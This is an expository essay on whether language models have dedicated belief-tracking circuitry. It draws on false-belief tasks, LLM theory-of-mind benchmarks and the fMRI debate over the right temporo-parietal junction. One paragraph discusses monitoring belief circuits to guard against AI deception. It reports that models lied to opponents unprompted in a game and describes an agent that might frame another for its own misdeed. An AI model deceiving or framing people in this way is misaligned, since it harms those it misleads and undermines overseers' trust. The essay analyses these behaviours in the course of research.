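# Should interpretability researchers expect dedicated belief-tracking circuitry in language models?

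## False-belief tasks, language models and the meaning of dedicated circuitry

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists usually test it with a false-belief task, which pairs a story about a character whose belief has become untrue with a question about what that character thinks or will do. Language models now answer many such questions correctly, and interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, want to know how. A model might contain circuitry that tracks beliefs and does little else, or it might use a more general process, such as looking up an earlier state of the world. Neuroscientists have debated the same two possibilities since 2003 for the right temporo-parietal junction (RTPJ), a patch of the human brain above and behind the right ear.

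### Jenny's chocolate and its photograph

Jenny puts her chocolate in the cupboard and goes outside. Alan moves it to the fridge. When Jenny comes back, where does she expect to find it?

Jenny will look in the cupboard, where she wrongly believes the chocolate is. The story is one of a set that Mitchell (2008), in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, showed to people in a brain scanner. It works as a test because Jenny's belief is false. If it were true, one could answer from the chocolate's actual location without thinking about Jenny. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made that point in 1978, and in 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on it. Four-year-olds generally passed, but most three-year-olds said that the character would look where the object really was.

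A false-photograph task is a control story with the same structure as a false-belief task, except that a photograph, map or drawing is out of date instead of a belief. For example, Jenny takes a photograph of the chocolate in the cupboard, and Alan moves the chocolate to the fridge while the film develops. If asked where the chocolate is in the photograph, the correct answer is the cupboard, even though the chocolate is now in the fridge. Answering doesn't require reasoning about what anyone believes.

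The photograph task comes from Zaitchik-Samet's *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989), which examined why three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks. Several psychologists blamed the child's theory of how minds work. One version of this idea was that young children take a belief to be a copy of the world, so they don't understand that it can be wrong. If the problem were only with minds, children should have no trouble with photographs. To test this, she taught children to use a Polaroid camera and then ran puppet skits with questions about beliefs or photographs. Photographs were no easier than beliefs. Three- and four-year-olds scored at chance on the photograph questions, and only the five-year-olds did better. When she added reminder questions in a second experiment, four-year-olds got 94% of the belief questions right and 72% of the photograph questions. She concluded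 that young children have a problem with representations in general, including beliefs.

Brain-imaging studies adopted the false-photograph control for a related reason. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, first compared belief stories with stories about hidden physical processes such as melting and rusting. The two sets were equally hard, but only the belief stories contained a false representation, so a brain region that processed any false representation would have seemed specific to beliefs. Photograph stories remove that difference because they also contain a false representation. They were, if anything, slightly harder, as participants took 2.8 seconds to answer them and 2.6 seconds to answer the belief stories.

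The match is still imperfect, because an old photograph remains a correct record of the moment it was taken, whereas Jenny is wrong about the present. The paired stories also often differ in more than whether they involve a mind. Mitchell's set includes a belief story about Jenny's chocolate and a control story about a drawing of a blue treehouse whose owners have since built a red one. A meta-analysis, *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, reprints a more closely matched pair, in which Julia either sees an ice-cream van set off for the lake and misses its turn towards the town hall, or photographs the van by the pond before it moves to the market place. Loose pairing is a bigger problem with language models than in brain imaging, because a model can pick up any regular difference in wording.

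### How well models answer

The argument about models began in February 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks, a score that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) puts at the level of a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman replied the same month with small changes to the stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known change. In the original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave the false-belief answer. Ullman took this as a sign that the model had learned the pattern of the test. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), later stress tests by Natalie Shapira and colleagues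 pointed to the same conclusion.

In 2024, Kosinski tested language models on forty new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis so that no model could have memorised them. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as a six-year-old. The results and the models are now dated, but Ullman's concern that a model can reach the right answer by the wrong method is still relevant.

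*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of open models, covering 41 whose weights anyone can download. It used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object while another either watches or is away, and checked whether each model gave the old or the new location the higher probability as the next word. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 74.5%, and human readers reached 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The models come from older families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Pythia, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

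Recent language models answer simple false-belief questions almost perfectly. Ackerman asked six models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, what a character with a false belief thought was in a container. With no written reasoning, they averaged 99.7%. Models did much worse when they had to act on the same stories. In Ackerman's game, a player can pay to tell a teammate what is in a container, which is worth doing only if the teammate has it wrong. Without written reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 performed at chance on this and the related tasks. A group of models with at least some success averaged 64.3% at separating true beliefs from false ones, where guessing gives 50%. When Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of who knew what, their average rose to 97.4%. So the models could use the information when it was given to them, but could not reliably work it out from the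 story in a form they could act on. When they could reason in writing first, the best of them scored close to perfect.

Comparisons with people depend heavily on the task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had six models create beliefs in characters, rather than infer them, by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, although its results varied more than theirs across settings.

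*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more complicated stories, with deception, misperception and delayed information, and required open-ended answers. On questions about one character's belief, GPT-6 Sol scored 92.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored 98% on Ackerman's false-belief question, scored 72.5%. Scores fell steeply as the questions nested more beliefs. On fourth-order questions (where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?), four models averaged 20.0%. People who could not reread the stories scored 6.7%, so the difficulty is not unique to language models.

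The same paper reports that nested questions in earlier benchmarks were much easier than they looked. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch the cake move, and each knows that the others watched, that one event is enough to answer where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. In Hi-ToM, a popular test, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions required a separate event for each layer of belief. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the answer to some shorter question or the object's real location.

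### Why a right answer leaves the mechanism open

A model could arrive at "cupboard" in at least three ways. It could use a separate record of what Jenny has seen. It could look up where the chocolate was when Jenny left, using the same lookup that answers the photograph question. Or it could follow a simple rule, such as naming the location that the story mentioned first. If Jenny instead watches the move through the window, the answer should become "fridge", but a model that names the first location would still say "cupboard". The other two methods are much harder to tell apart from the model's answers, because looking up where the chocolate was when Jenny could last see it also gives "fridge".

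In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, a study of economic games, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the general point that people and models can make identical choices through different processes. Trott and colleagues found a small, concrete example. Models leaned more towards the old location when a passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the", and this effect was separate from any effect of what John had seen. People showed the same tendency, about as strongly. It probably arises because English speakers often use "thinks" for things that may not be true. In a test made up only of false-belief stories, that habit would raise a model's score even if the model didn't track what John had seen.

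Better behavioural tests can rule out some explanations. Among the models that could handle Ackerman's game without written reasoning, scores fell when the game added changes in what a character knew or believed, but not when it added irrelevant events. This suggests some kind of real tracking, but we cannot tell from scores whether the same machinery also tracks what a photograph shows.

### Looking inside brains and models

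Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygenation of blood in the cortex that lag a few seconds behind the activity of nearby neurons (Saxe, 2009, *Theory of mind neural basis*). The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and returns one number for each voxel per scan. Mitchell's voxels measured 3.75 by 3.75 by 5 millimetres, so each could contain something like a million neurons. Two neighbouring populations with different functions can therefore look like one region. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) raised this possibility about the RTPJ in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*.

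Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. The model has a stack of layers, often dozens, and each computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, at the end of "Jenny thinks the chocolate is in the", one or more heads have to bring forward "cupboard" or something that stands for it. The rest of the layer transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A unit is one coordinate of the activation vector at a given layer. It is a model's closest equivalent to a voxel, except that researchers can measure it exactly and change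 it at will.

Researchers have three main tools for this. One is a probe, a simple classifier they train to predict a property, such as where Jenny thinks the chocolate is, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures what the model can no longer do. If accuracy on belief questions drops sharply, either the model was relying on that component or removing it disrupted later computations.

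Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, say from a story where Jenny watched the move into one where she did not. If the answer changes from "cupboard" to "fridge", that activation carried information that led the model to different answers in the two stories.

### Four things "dedicated" can mean

The weakest claim is that the component responds more to belief stories than to matched controls. Saxe and Kanwisher set two conditions for calling a brain region selective in this way. It must respond more to stories that invite reasoning about beliefs, true or false, than to logically similar stories without people. It must also respond to a person's mental states, not merely to the person's presence.

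Necessity means that removing the component impairs belief reasoning. Exclusive use means that the component does nothing else, so removing it doesn't affect the system's answers to photograph questions or its other skills. Separateness concerns format or location. Beliefs might have their own directions in a model's activation space, or their own cluster of voxels or attention heads.

A unit can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a unit might become active whenever a text contains "thinks" or "believes". It would be selective, since "Jenny thinks" would activate it and "in the photograph" would not. But with the unit set to zero, the model would still answer "cupboard", because other units carry the same information. The unit might also help a little with the grammar of "I think it will rain", which doesn't involve tracking anyone's belief. And it might sit among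 units for other verbs and encode its verbs in the same way. Such a unit would have only one of the four properties, yet a search for belief-selective units would rank it near the top.

An attention head that fetches an object's earlier location fails to qualify as specialised for a different reason. Without it, the model cannot answer the question about Jenny or the one about the photograph, and the head may be equally active in both. This is reuse, in which the same component does the same job in belief reasoning and in non-mental tasks. A component is specialised only if the model needs it for belief reasoning and needs it much less, or not at all, for matched non-mental tasks. A model could also combine specialised and reused parts by storing Jenny's belief in a separate subspace, a small set of directions that researchers can change independently of the rest, and retrieving it with a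 general-purpose head.

If belief tracking ran on parts that do little else, developers could watch those parts for signs that a model was representing what a user or an overseer does not know, or turn them down and leave other skills intact. This could help guard against deception. Slater and colleagues describe an agent that might frame another for its own misdeed by making misleading evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. In Ackerman's game, whose rules allowed lying, models that reasoned in writing lied to their opponents unprompted. If belief tracking instead reuses parts that do other work, a monitor on those parts would also go off whenever a model compared an old map with a new one, and turning them down would damage the model's memory for where things used to be. Developers might still be able to change a particular belief that a model attributes to a particular person,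 but they could not turn off all belief tracking without affecting other skills.

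## Brain imaging that compares belief with photographs and with attention

Most experiments in this dispute start with a functional localiser, which finds the voxels that respond more to one set of stimuli than to another. Here the sets are false-belief stories and false-photograph stories. Saxe and Kanwisher introduced this contrast in the second of their two experiments, and researchers on both sides have used it since, often with the same stories.

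### Belief minus photograph

In the first experiment, 25 people read belief stories and stories about physical processes such as melting. In 22 of them, voxels near the temporo-parietal junction responded more to the belief stories. Fourteen people showed the effect on both sides of the brain, five only on the left and three only on the right, so the effect was not specific to the right side in this experiment. The region also responded to stories about people acting on true beliefs, such as Jane taking a detour around a crane on her way to work. On the right, the signal rose 0.22% above its resting level for these stories and 0.02% for descriptions of objects.

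Seven of the 25 also took part in the second experiment, which used the photograph stories. Saxe and Kanwisher could therefore locate each person's region with the first set of stories and measure its response with the second. fMRI is noisy, so if researchers choose the voxels that respond most to some belief stories and then report those voxels' response to the same stories, chance noise inflates the result. With the second set, the signal rose by 1.6% for beliefs and 0.7% for photographs.

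So the response to photographs was less than half as large, but it was not zero. Saxe's later chapter *The right temporo-parietal junction*, which argues for specialisation, describes RTPJ activity during stories about photographs, maps and signs as no different from rest. That is hard to reconcile with the results from those seven people. Rest is also an unsteady baseline, and in Mitchell's experiment RTPJ activity fell below its resting level during both kinds of story. The difference between the two kinds is consistent across laboratories, but the claim that RTPJ activity stays at its resting level during photograph stories is not.

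### Background, hunger and thoughts

The second experiment tested whether the region that responds to belief stories responds to any information about people. Fourteen people also read descriptions of someone's appearance, for example that Emily was always the tallest in her class. The region responded no more to these than to a paragraph about the solar system. It responded more to stories about what somebody wanted.

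Saxe and Wexler (2005), in *Making sense of another mind*, separated facts about a person from the person's mental states within a single story. Twelve people read stories that appeared on screen in stages, starting with a character's background. In one version, Andrew lives in Philadelphia and has an excellent marriage. In another, he and his wife have joined a cult where affairs are common. About six seconds later, participants read what Andrew wanted. He either hated the idea of his wife having an affair or thought it would be fun.

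The RTPJ responded weakly to the background, whether it was familiar (0.22%) or foreign (0.27%), and its response rose once the mental state appeared. The left temporo-parietal junction responded to background about as much as to mental states, and more to foreign backgrounds than to familiar ones, which is one reason the debate came to centre on the right side. To show that the RTPJ's response to background was low, Saxe and Wexler compared it with the response to belief stories from the localiser. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the same stories had been used to pick out the region.

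Saxe and Wexler also found that the RTPJ responded more strongly when Andrew's mental state did not fit his background, as when the Andrew from Philadelphia would enjoy his wife's affair or the Andrew from the cult would hate it. The effect of this mismatch was F = 18.71. F compares the variation an experimental condition produces with the remaining variation, and it is about 1 when the condition makes no difference. Saxe and Wexler thought that readers were working to build a coherent picture of Andrew's mind. A sceptic could answer that the region was responding to surprise, because mismatches are surprising.

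Saxe and Powell (2006), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, tested whether the RTPJ responds to all internal states, including those such as hunger and fever that are not thoughts about anything. Twelve people read about characters' looks, their bodily sensations (Sheila has skipped breakfast and is starving) and their thoughts (Nicky works out which flight must be his sister's). The researchers located the RTPJ with separate stories, so the test avoided the selection problem. RTPJ signal changed by −0.16% for appearance, 0.09% for sensations and 0.61% for thoughts. Empathy is unlikely to explain the difference, because a pilot group of 17 readers had reported more empathy with the characters in the sensation stories than with those in the thought stories. Many researchers then regarded the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, as the seat of theory of mind, but it did not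 respond reliably more to thoughts.

The three papers make a good case that, among facts about people, the RTPJ responds selectively to what they think and want. But all of their comparisons used stories or pictures. Attention researchers had been reporting activity in the same part of the brain in tasks that used arrows and flashing symbols, and Saxe and Kanwisher had said in a footnote that someone should test the connection directly.

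### Mitchell's cueing task

Mitchell scanned 20 people while they did both tasks, using a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnet (stronger magnets give a clearer signal). He used Saxe's belief and photograph stories.

The attention task used only simple shapes, with no people or stories. A cross appeared between two empty boxes. Part of it turned into an arrow pointing at one box for 0.8 seconds, then turned back. Between half a second and two seconds later, an asterisk flashed in one box for a tenth of a second, and the participant pressed a key to show which side it was on. The arrow pointed to the correct box on 120 trials and the wrong one on 40. When it was wrong, the participant had to shift attention from the expected box to the other. Responses took 354 milliseconds after a correct arrow and 409 after a misleading one, so people were using the arrow.

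The region that responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about photographs also responded more to miscued targets than to correctly cued ones. In the group average, this difference was marginal (t = 1.83), passing the usual 5% threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The evidence was stronger when Mitchell located the region separately in each person, which worked for 18 of the 20 (t = 2.91, p < 0.01). The other regions that responded more to the belief stories, including medial prefrontal cortex, showed no such effect.

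The attention effect was also small. Averaged over those 18 people, the response to beliefs exceeded the response to photographs by 0.52 in the units of Mitchell's statistical model, while the response to miscued targets exceeded the response to correctly cued ones by only 0.03. Five people responded more to correctly cued targets. Mitchell warned against comparing the sizes of the two differences, because the analysis could pool the signal over 14 seconds of story and question but had to detect the response to a brief flash in the attention task. Any real attention effect, however small, would be enough to show that the region is not used exclusively for beliefs.

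The cueing task might involve beliefs after all, since someone who follows a wrong arrow has, in a sense, a false belief about where the asterisk will appear. Mitchell considered this objection and gave several replies. An earlier experiment had found activity within a few voxels of the same place when people saw distracting letters in the colour they were looking for, and it is hard to find a false belief there. Also, if a participant's own expectations count as beliefs, the photograph stories should activate the region too, because readers form expectations about what the photograph will show.

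Mitchell was more troubled by another possibility, that the RTPJ might do one job when it works with medial prefrontal cortex and a different job when it works with the regions that control attention. Activity in the same place would then not imply the same process. Brain imaging of this kind cannot rule this out, because it measures how active a region is, not what it computes.

### The distance between peaks

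Imaging papers usually report the spot where an effect was strongest, called the peak, as three coordinates in a standard brain template. Before running the experiment, Mitchell had collected published peaks from three belief studies, all from Saxe's group, and five attention studies. The average belief peak and the average attention peak were 7.82 mm apart. Peaks from different belief studies were 8.97 mm apart on average, and peaks from different attention studies were 11.16 mm apart. Mitchell argued that if the belief and attention peaks came from different places, they should vary more between the two kinds of study than within either kind, but they seemed to vary less.

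The 7.82 mm figure can't be compared with the 8.97 and 11.16 mm figures, because it is the distance between two averages, while they are averages of distances between single studies. Averaging cancels out scatter, so two school classes can have almost the same average height even though two pupils typically differ by ten centimetres. This can happen even if one class really is a little taller. A fair comparison pairs each belief study with each attention study. The 15 resulting distances, calculated from Mitchell's table, average about 12.1 mm, slightly more than the average distance within either kind of study.

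The published peaks are weak evidence for two separate locations, but eight studies and a margin of about a millimetre over the attention figure are too little to settle the question. Scholz and colleagues pointed out one suggestive pattern, which is that the average attention peak lay 7 mm higher in the brain than the average belief peak.

### How a scan can merge two regions

Suppose two groups of neurons lie 8 mm apart, one active only for beliefs and the other only when attention shifts. An ordinary scan could still show them as one region, because voxels are large and shared blood vessels spread the oxygen signal beyond the neurons that caused it.

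Researchers then smooth the images to reduce noise, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values in and around it. In the usual method, the weight at distance *d*, relative to the centre, is 2 to the power −4*d*²/*w*², where *w* is the width of the smoothing curve at half its height. Mitchell used a width of 8 mm, so a signal still has 21% of its central weight 6 mm from its source. With the 2.5 mm width that Scholz and colleagues chose, it has almost none at that distance.

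Averaging across people can also make separate regions appear to overlap. In Mitchell's data, individual belief peaks lay between 4 and 21 mm from the group's peak, so one person's belief region can be in the same place as another person's attention region. The group average will then show both effects there, even if they don't overlap in any individual. Saxe prefers to locate the region in each person separately because this avoids the problem. But that method can still mix regions to a lesser degree, because researchers usually average all the voxels in a person's region. If a tenth of those voxels belong to the neighbouring region, the average will show a weak response to that region's task.

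Mitchell anticipated much of this. He repeated the analysis on unsmoothed images and still found the cueing effect (one-tailed, p < 0.04). He also raised the threshold until only the 11 voxels with the most reliable preference for beliefs remained. If the attention signal were leaking in from a neighbouring region, it should have weakened as the region shrank towards its core, but it was slightly larger. This is the hardest of his results to explain as leakage, although 11 voxels in the processed images cover only about as much brain as four of the voxels the scanner originally measured, and later analysis can't recover detail the scanner didn't record.

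### Smaller voxels

Scholz and colleagues, with Saxe as senior author, repeated the comparison using a stronger scanner and voxels about one-fourteenth the volume. Participants pressed the same button whichever side the asterisk appeared on, so a misleading arrow could not also lead them to prepare the wrong finger.

| | Mitchell | Scholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 21 |
| Magnet | 1.5 tesla | 3 tesla |
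| Voxel, counting the gap between slices | 3.75 × 3.75 × 6 mm | 1.6 × 1.6 × 2.4 mm |
| Width of smoothing | 8 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Miscued trials per person | 40 | 16 to 24 |
| Response of the group's belief region to miscued targets | t = 1.83 | t = 4.9 |

A voxel counted as shared only if it passed the statistical threshold for both tasks separately. In the 11 people who had a detectable region for each task, shared voxels averaged 3% of all active voxels and never exceeded 10%. In the group average, they made up 2%.

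These percentages depend heavily on how well the scan can detect each effect. In a patch of 100 voxels that all serve both tasks, the scan might detect a strong effect of the belief stories in 90 voxels and a weak effect of the arrows in 10. By chance, about 9 voxels would pass both tests, out of roughly 91 that pass at least one. The measured overlap would be about 10%, although the two tasks use exactly the same tissue.

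The real data had a similar imbalance. At the same threshold, the belief stories activated 320 voxels in the group average and the cueing task only 16. The two regions shared seven voxels, which is 2% of all active voxels but nearly half of the attention voxels. Even if all 16 had fallen inside the belief region, the overlap would have been only 5%. Scholz and colleagues knew that the two tasks might differ in power, and also ran a fairer comparison. They tightened the threshold for beliefs and loosened it for attention, which gave regions of 82 and 72 voxels. The overlap was still just 5%, when it could have been close to 90%. This is much better evidence for separation than the 2% or the 3%.

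Unequal power affects the positions of the peaks less, because a weak effect makes a peak harder to locate but does not shift it in any particular direction. In the 11 individuals, the attention peak lay on average 9 mm above the belief peak (p = 0.03). For the whole group, Scholz and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 150 samples of 21 from their participants, with repeats allowed, and locating the peaks in each sample. They reported that the attention peak was higher by 6 to 10 mm (99.9% confidence interval). This interval is probably too narrow, because it appears to treat the 150 samples as independent observations when they all come from the same 21 people. Still, the direction matches both the individual brains and the older published peaks. A 2007 meta-analysis had found a similar gap of 10 mm, though the researchers who ran it thought the gap was small enough for both peaks to belong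 to a single region.

Scholz and colleagues also looked at the pattern of voxel responses within each region. If one population of neurons drove both effects, voxels that responded strongly to beliefs should also have responded strongly to miscued targets. They found almost no correlation. But the cueing effect in single voxels was weak, so noise alone could have hidden a modest correlation.

Yet the result that had started the argument also replicated, and more strongly. The belief region still responded more to miscued than to correctly cued targets (t = 4.9), and the attention region still responded more to beliefs than to photographs (t = 3.8). The same held in the 11 individuals. Scholz and colleagues attributed this to signal leaking between neighbouring regions. That may be right, but their small voxels and light smoothing left less room for leakage than Mitchell's methods did, which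 makes the explanation easier to test and a little harder to accept. The data fit either two specialised regions with a blurred border or a single stretch of cortex that takes part in both tasks, with the balance shifting over about a centimetre. They rule out, fairly convincingly, the possibility that beliefs and attention activate the RTPJ in one identical pattern.

### Surprise in place of a cue

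Belief stories may just be more surprising than photograph stories, in which case the localiser finds a region that responds to surprising events. The debate over location did not address this simpler worry, though Saxe and Wexler's results with mismatched characters had suggested it.

In *What gets the attention of the temporo-parietal junction?*, Young, Dodell-Feder and Saxe (2010) had seventeen people read short stories about mental or physical states, with ordinary and strange stories of each kind. In a strange mental story, someone might think that watering house plants will make them burst into flames. In a strange physical story, tap water might taste of milk chocolate. Participants later rated the strange stories as far more surprising than the ordinary ones, and the mental and physical stories as about equally surprising.

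In the RTPJ, mental content made a clear difference (F = 11.28, p = 0.004). Surprise did not (F = 1.22, p = 0.29).

The null result for surprise, from 17 people, does not show that surprise has no effect. The 95% confidence interval implied by F = 1.22 runs from a small effect in the opposite direction to nearly three times the difference that Young and colleagues observed. If the effect of surprise varied between people about as much as the effect of mental content did, the top of that interval is almost as large as the effect of content. Mitchell found a cueing effect in the group-defined region, and a study of 17 people would detect an effect of that size, relative to the variation between people, only about a third of the time.

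The null result still has some value as evidence. A second region, in the upper part of medial prefrontal cortex, responded more to the strange stories, so they were strange enough to affect brain activity. The result also counts against the strongest version of the worry, that surprise fully explains why the first region responds more to belief stories. If it did, the difference should have disappeared once Young and colleagues had equalised surprise, but the region still responded more to mental content.

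The responses in this experiment were unusually weak, however, with conditions differing by 0.1 to 0.2% of the signal where the laboratory typically saw 0.5 to 0.8%. At a very lenient threshold, a small cluster near the RTPJ did respond to surprise, though it did not overlap with the part that responded to mental content. The finding also fits poorly with Saxe and Wexler's, in which unexpected mental states raised the RTPJ's response. Young and colleagues suggested that Saxe and Wexler's readers had to reconcile an odd desire with a character's background, whereas their own readers met a single odd belief and had no background to reconcile it with. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

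The experiment also leaves Mitchell's objection unresolved. Reading about chocolate-flavoured water is quite different from shifting attention from the left box to the right, so a region could respond to one without responding to the other. Young and colleagues acknowledged that further work was needed to establish how the two kinds of attention are related.

### Signs in place of photographs

Some researchers doubted that the photograph stories were the right control. Josef Perner, who had helped to invent the false-belief test, objected that an outdated photograph isn't false. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, a later paper from his group, argues that a character's false belief conflicts with the reader's perspective on the present, while an old photograph does not. If the RTPJ dealt with conflicting perspectives in general, it would respond more strongly to belief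 stories than to photograph stories, and the localiser would make it look like a region for beliefs.

A misleading sign removes that difference. Suppose a pie is labeled "apple" but contains pears. The label is wrong about the pie as it is now, just as Mary is if she believes it. The label is wrong even if no one in the story has read it.

Research on child development gave reason to expect a link between reasoning about signs and reasoning about beliefs. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, noted that typically developing children do about equally well on false-belief tasks and on logically equivalent problems about non-mental representations. But many children with autism who fail false-belief tasks do well with false signs and maps.

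In 2006 Perner, Aichhorn and colleagues scanned adults reading false-sign stories alongside belief and photograph stories. The left temporo-parietal junction responded to false signs as well as to false beliefs, and more to both than to the other controls. The right temporo-parietal junction responded to beliefs but not to signs. These results support the perspective account on the left and count against it on the right. They are more persuasive coming from the group that had proposed the account than they would have been from Saxe's laboratory. Saxe interprets them the same way, writing in her chapter that the left side helps people think about representations of any kind and the right side is specific to thoughts.

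*Neural correlates of true and false belief reasoning (2007)* fits less neatly with the other studies. It used cartoons in which a character either saw an object move or missed it. The right temporo-parietal junction (RTPJ) was more active for false beliefs than for true ones, and neither the right nor the left junction appeared in the activation common to both. The researchers concluded that the region might deal with mental states that create a difference in perspective. Saxe and Kanwisher's first condition for selectivity was that a region respond to reasoning about both true and false beliefs, and the response to their story about Jane and the crane had met it. The cartoons may have failed to produce that response because a viewer can predict what a well-informed character will do from where the object is, without thinking about the character's belief. If so, the two results are compatible.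 Another reading is that the RTPJ responds when a view of the world departs from the facts, but only if that view belongs to a mind.

Even if Saxe is right about the RTPJ, a false-belief task also relies heavily on other brain regions. Regions in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the upper side of the frontal lobe, and in the upper parietal lobe were equally active for belief and photograph stories. Saxe thinks these regions select between competing answers, such as "cupboard" and "fridge", which both tasks require. She thinks the RTPJ has the narrower role of representing that someone thinks or wants something, and expects it to depend on the shared regions to turn that representation into an answer.

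## Pooled imaging data and theories of what the brain region computes

The experiments described so far each scanned 25 people or fewer, and the peaks they reported for the same task can lie a centimetre apart. Meta-analyses pool many such experiments to get a more reliable result. The usual method, activation likelihood estimation, uses only the published peaks. Researchers replace each peak with a blurred ball, since its exact position is uncertain, and combine the balls from every experiment on one kind of task. They then look for places where the balls overlap more than they would if the peaks were placed at random.

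Pooling averages out the quirks of small samples and single laboratories, but it loses information. A peak does not show how far the activity spread, and brains vary unusually widely between people around the RTPJ. Kubit and Jack (2013), in *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, point out that pooled peaks can show that two tasks have different distributions, but not that the same tissue serves both. Carter and Huettel (2013), in *A nexus model of the temporal–parietal junction*, compare meta-analysis to a popularity contest, in which an influential mistake can persist long after a better study has corrected it.

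### From the front of the region to the back

Attention researchers had usually grouped the cueing task that Mitchell used with the oddball task, in which people watch or listen to a stream of identical stimuli and respond to a rare different one. Unlike a misleading arrow, the rare stimulus doesn't usually require people to shift their attention to a new place.

Kubit and Jack pooled imaging results separately for three kinds of task, using 12 papers on oddball tasks, 14 on cueing and 12 on theory of mind. The oddball peak lay furthest forward, in the supramarginal gyrus. The cueing peak was 10 mm behind it, and the theory-of-mind peak was another 8 mm back, at the angular gyrus. The cueing and theory-of-mind areas partly overlapped.

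Kubit and Jack then used scans of 396 people at rest to find which other brain regions had activity that correlated with activity at each peak. The theory-of-mind peak correlated with the default mode network, a set of regions that become less active when people concentrate on the outside world. The oddball peak correlated with regions that become active in demanding tasks, and the two patterns did not overlap. The cueing peak's pattern looked like a blend of the two, and no third network was needed to explain it.

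Kubit and Jack suggest that concentrating on a screen pushes activity in the belief region below its resting level. When a misleading arrow breaks that concentration, activity rises again, which looks like activation on a scan even though the person isn't thinking about anyone's mind. This would explain why Scholz and colleagues found that the belief region responded to miscued targets, without any signal spreading from a neighbouring region. The idea can be tested, because it predicts that the signal will recover to about its resting level and not go far beyond it. But Kubit and Jack inferred it from pooled peaks and resting scans, and did not vary how hard people were concentrating. Standard ways of processing resting scans can also create spurious negative correlations, which weakens the evidence that the two networks suppress each other.

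Krall, Rottschy and colleagues (2014), in *The role of the right temporoparietal junction in attention and social interaction*, left out oddball tasks and compared 25 cueing experiments with 29 false-belief experiments, covering 798 people. They used many of the same papers as Kubit and Jack, so the two meta-analyses are not independent. Only one area in the brain showed convergence for both tasks, a cluster of 111 voxels in the front part of the RTPJ, about a fifth the size of the belief cluster there. Further back, 292 voxels showed more convergence for beliefs than for cueing.

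Krall and colleagues conclude that the back part of the RTPJ seems exclusively social, while the front part handles a shift of attention that both tasks need. "Exclusively" is too strong, because a larger effect for beliefs doesn't mean that attention has no effect there. No part of the RTPJ showed reliably more convergence for attention than for beliefs, which is odd because most of the attention cluster lay outside the belief cluster. The comparison may have lacked the power to find a difference.

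The shared area may also reflect the choice of control conditions. Only 11 of the 29 false-belief experiments used photograph or map stories as the control. Most of the others compared false beliefs with true beliefs, physical events or unconnected sentences, which don't make readers set aside where an object really is. False-belief stories could therefore activate an attention-shifting area more than these controls do, even if photograph or map stories would activate it just as much. Pooling only the 11 experiments with photograph or map controls would be a better test.

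### Five tasks, split into components

Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, looked for sources of activity instead of peaks. They used five tasks:

- reading belief and photograph stories
- recognising words studied earlier
- judging how aware a cartoon face called Kevin was of a nearby object
- a cueing task modelled on Mitchell's
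- counting rare rows of Xs among rows of Os

These were five separate experiments with 19 or 20 people in each and 66 in total. Fourteen people did both the story task and the cueing task.

Their method, independent component analysis, treats the signal in each voxel as a mixture of several hidden sources and tries to separate them, much as one might separate the voices in a room using recordings from several microphones. Each recovered source, called a component, has a time course and a map, and the maps can overlap. Igelström and colleagues counted a component as involved in a task if it responded to the main condition, such as belief stories, and responded more strongly to it than to the control condition.

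A component at the back of the temporo-parietal junction, on both sides of the brain, met this standard only in the belief task. Its response to photograph stories was not reliably different from zero, which fits Saxe's description of the RTPJ better than her early data did. The cueing task had a component further forward, and the oddball task had one further forward still, the same order Kubit and Jack had found. But one component, high in the right angular gyrus, was active in all five tasks. It was connected to the frontoparietal control network, which helps coordinate many kinds of task.

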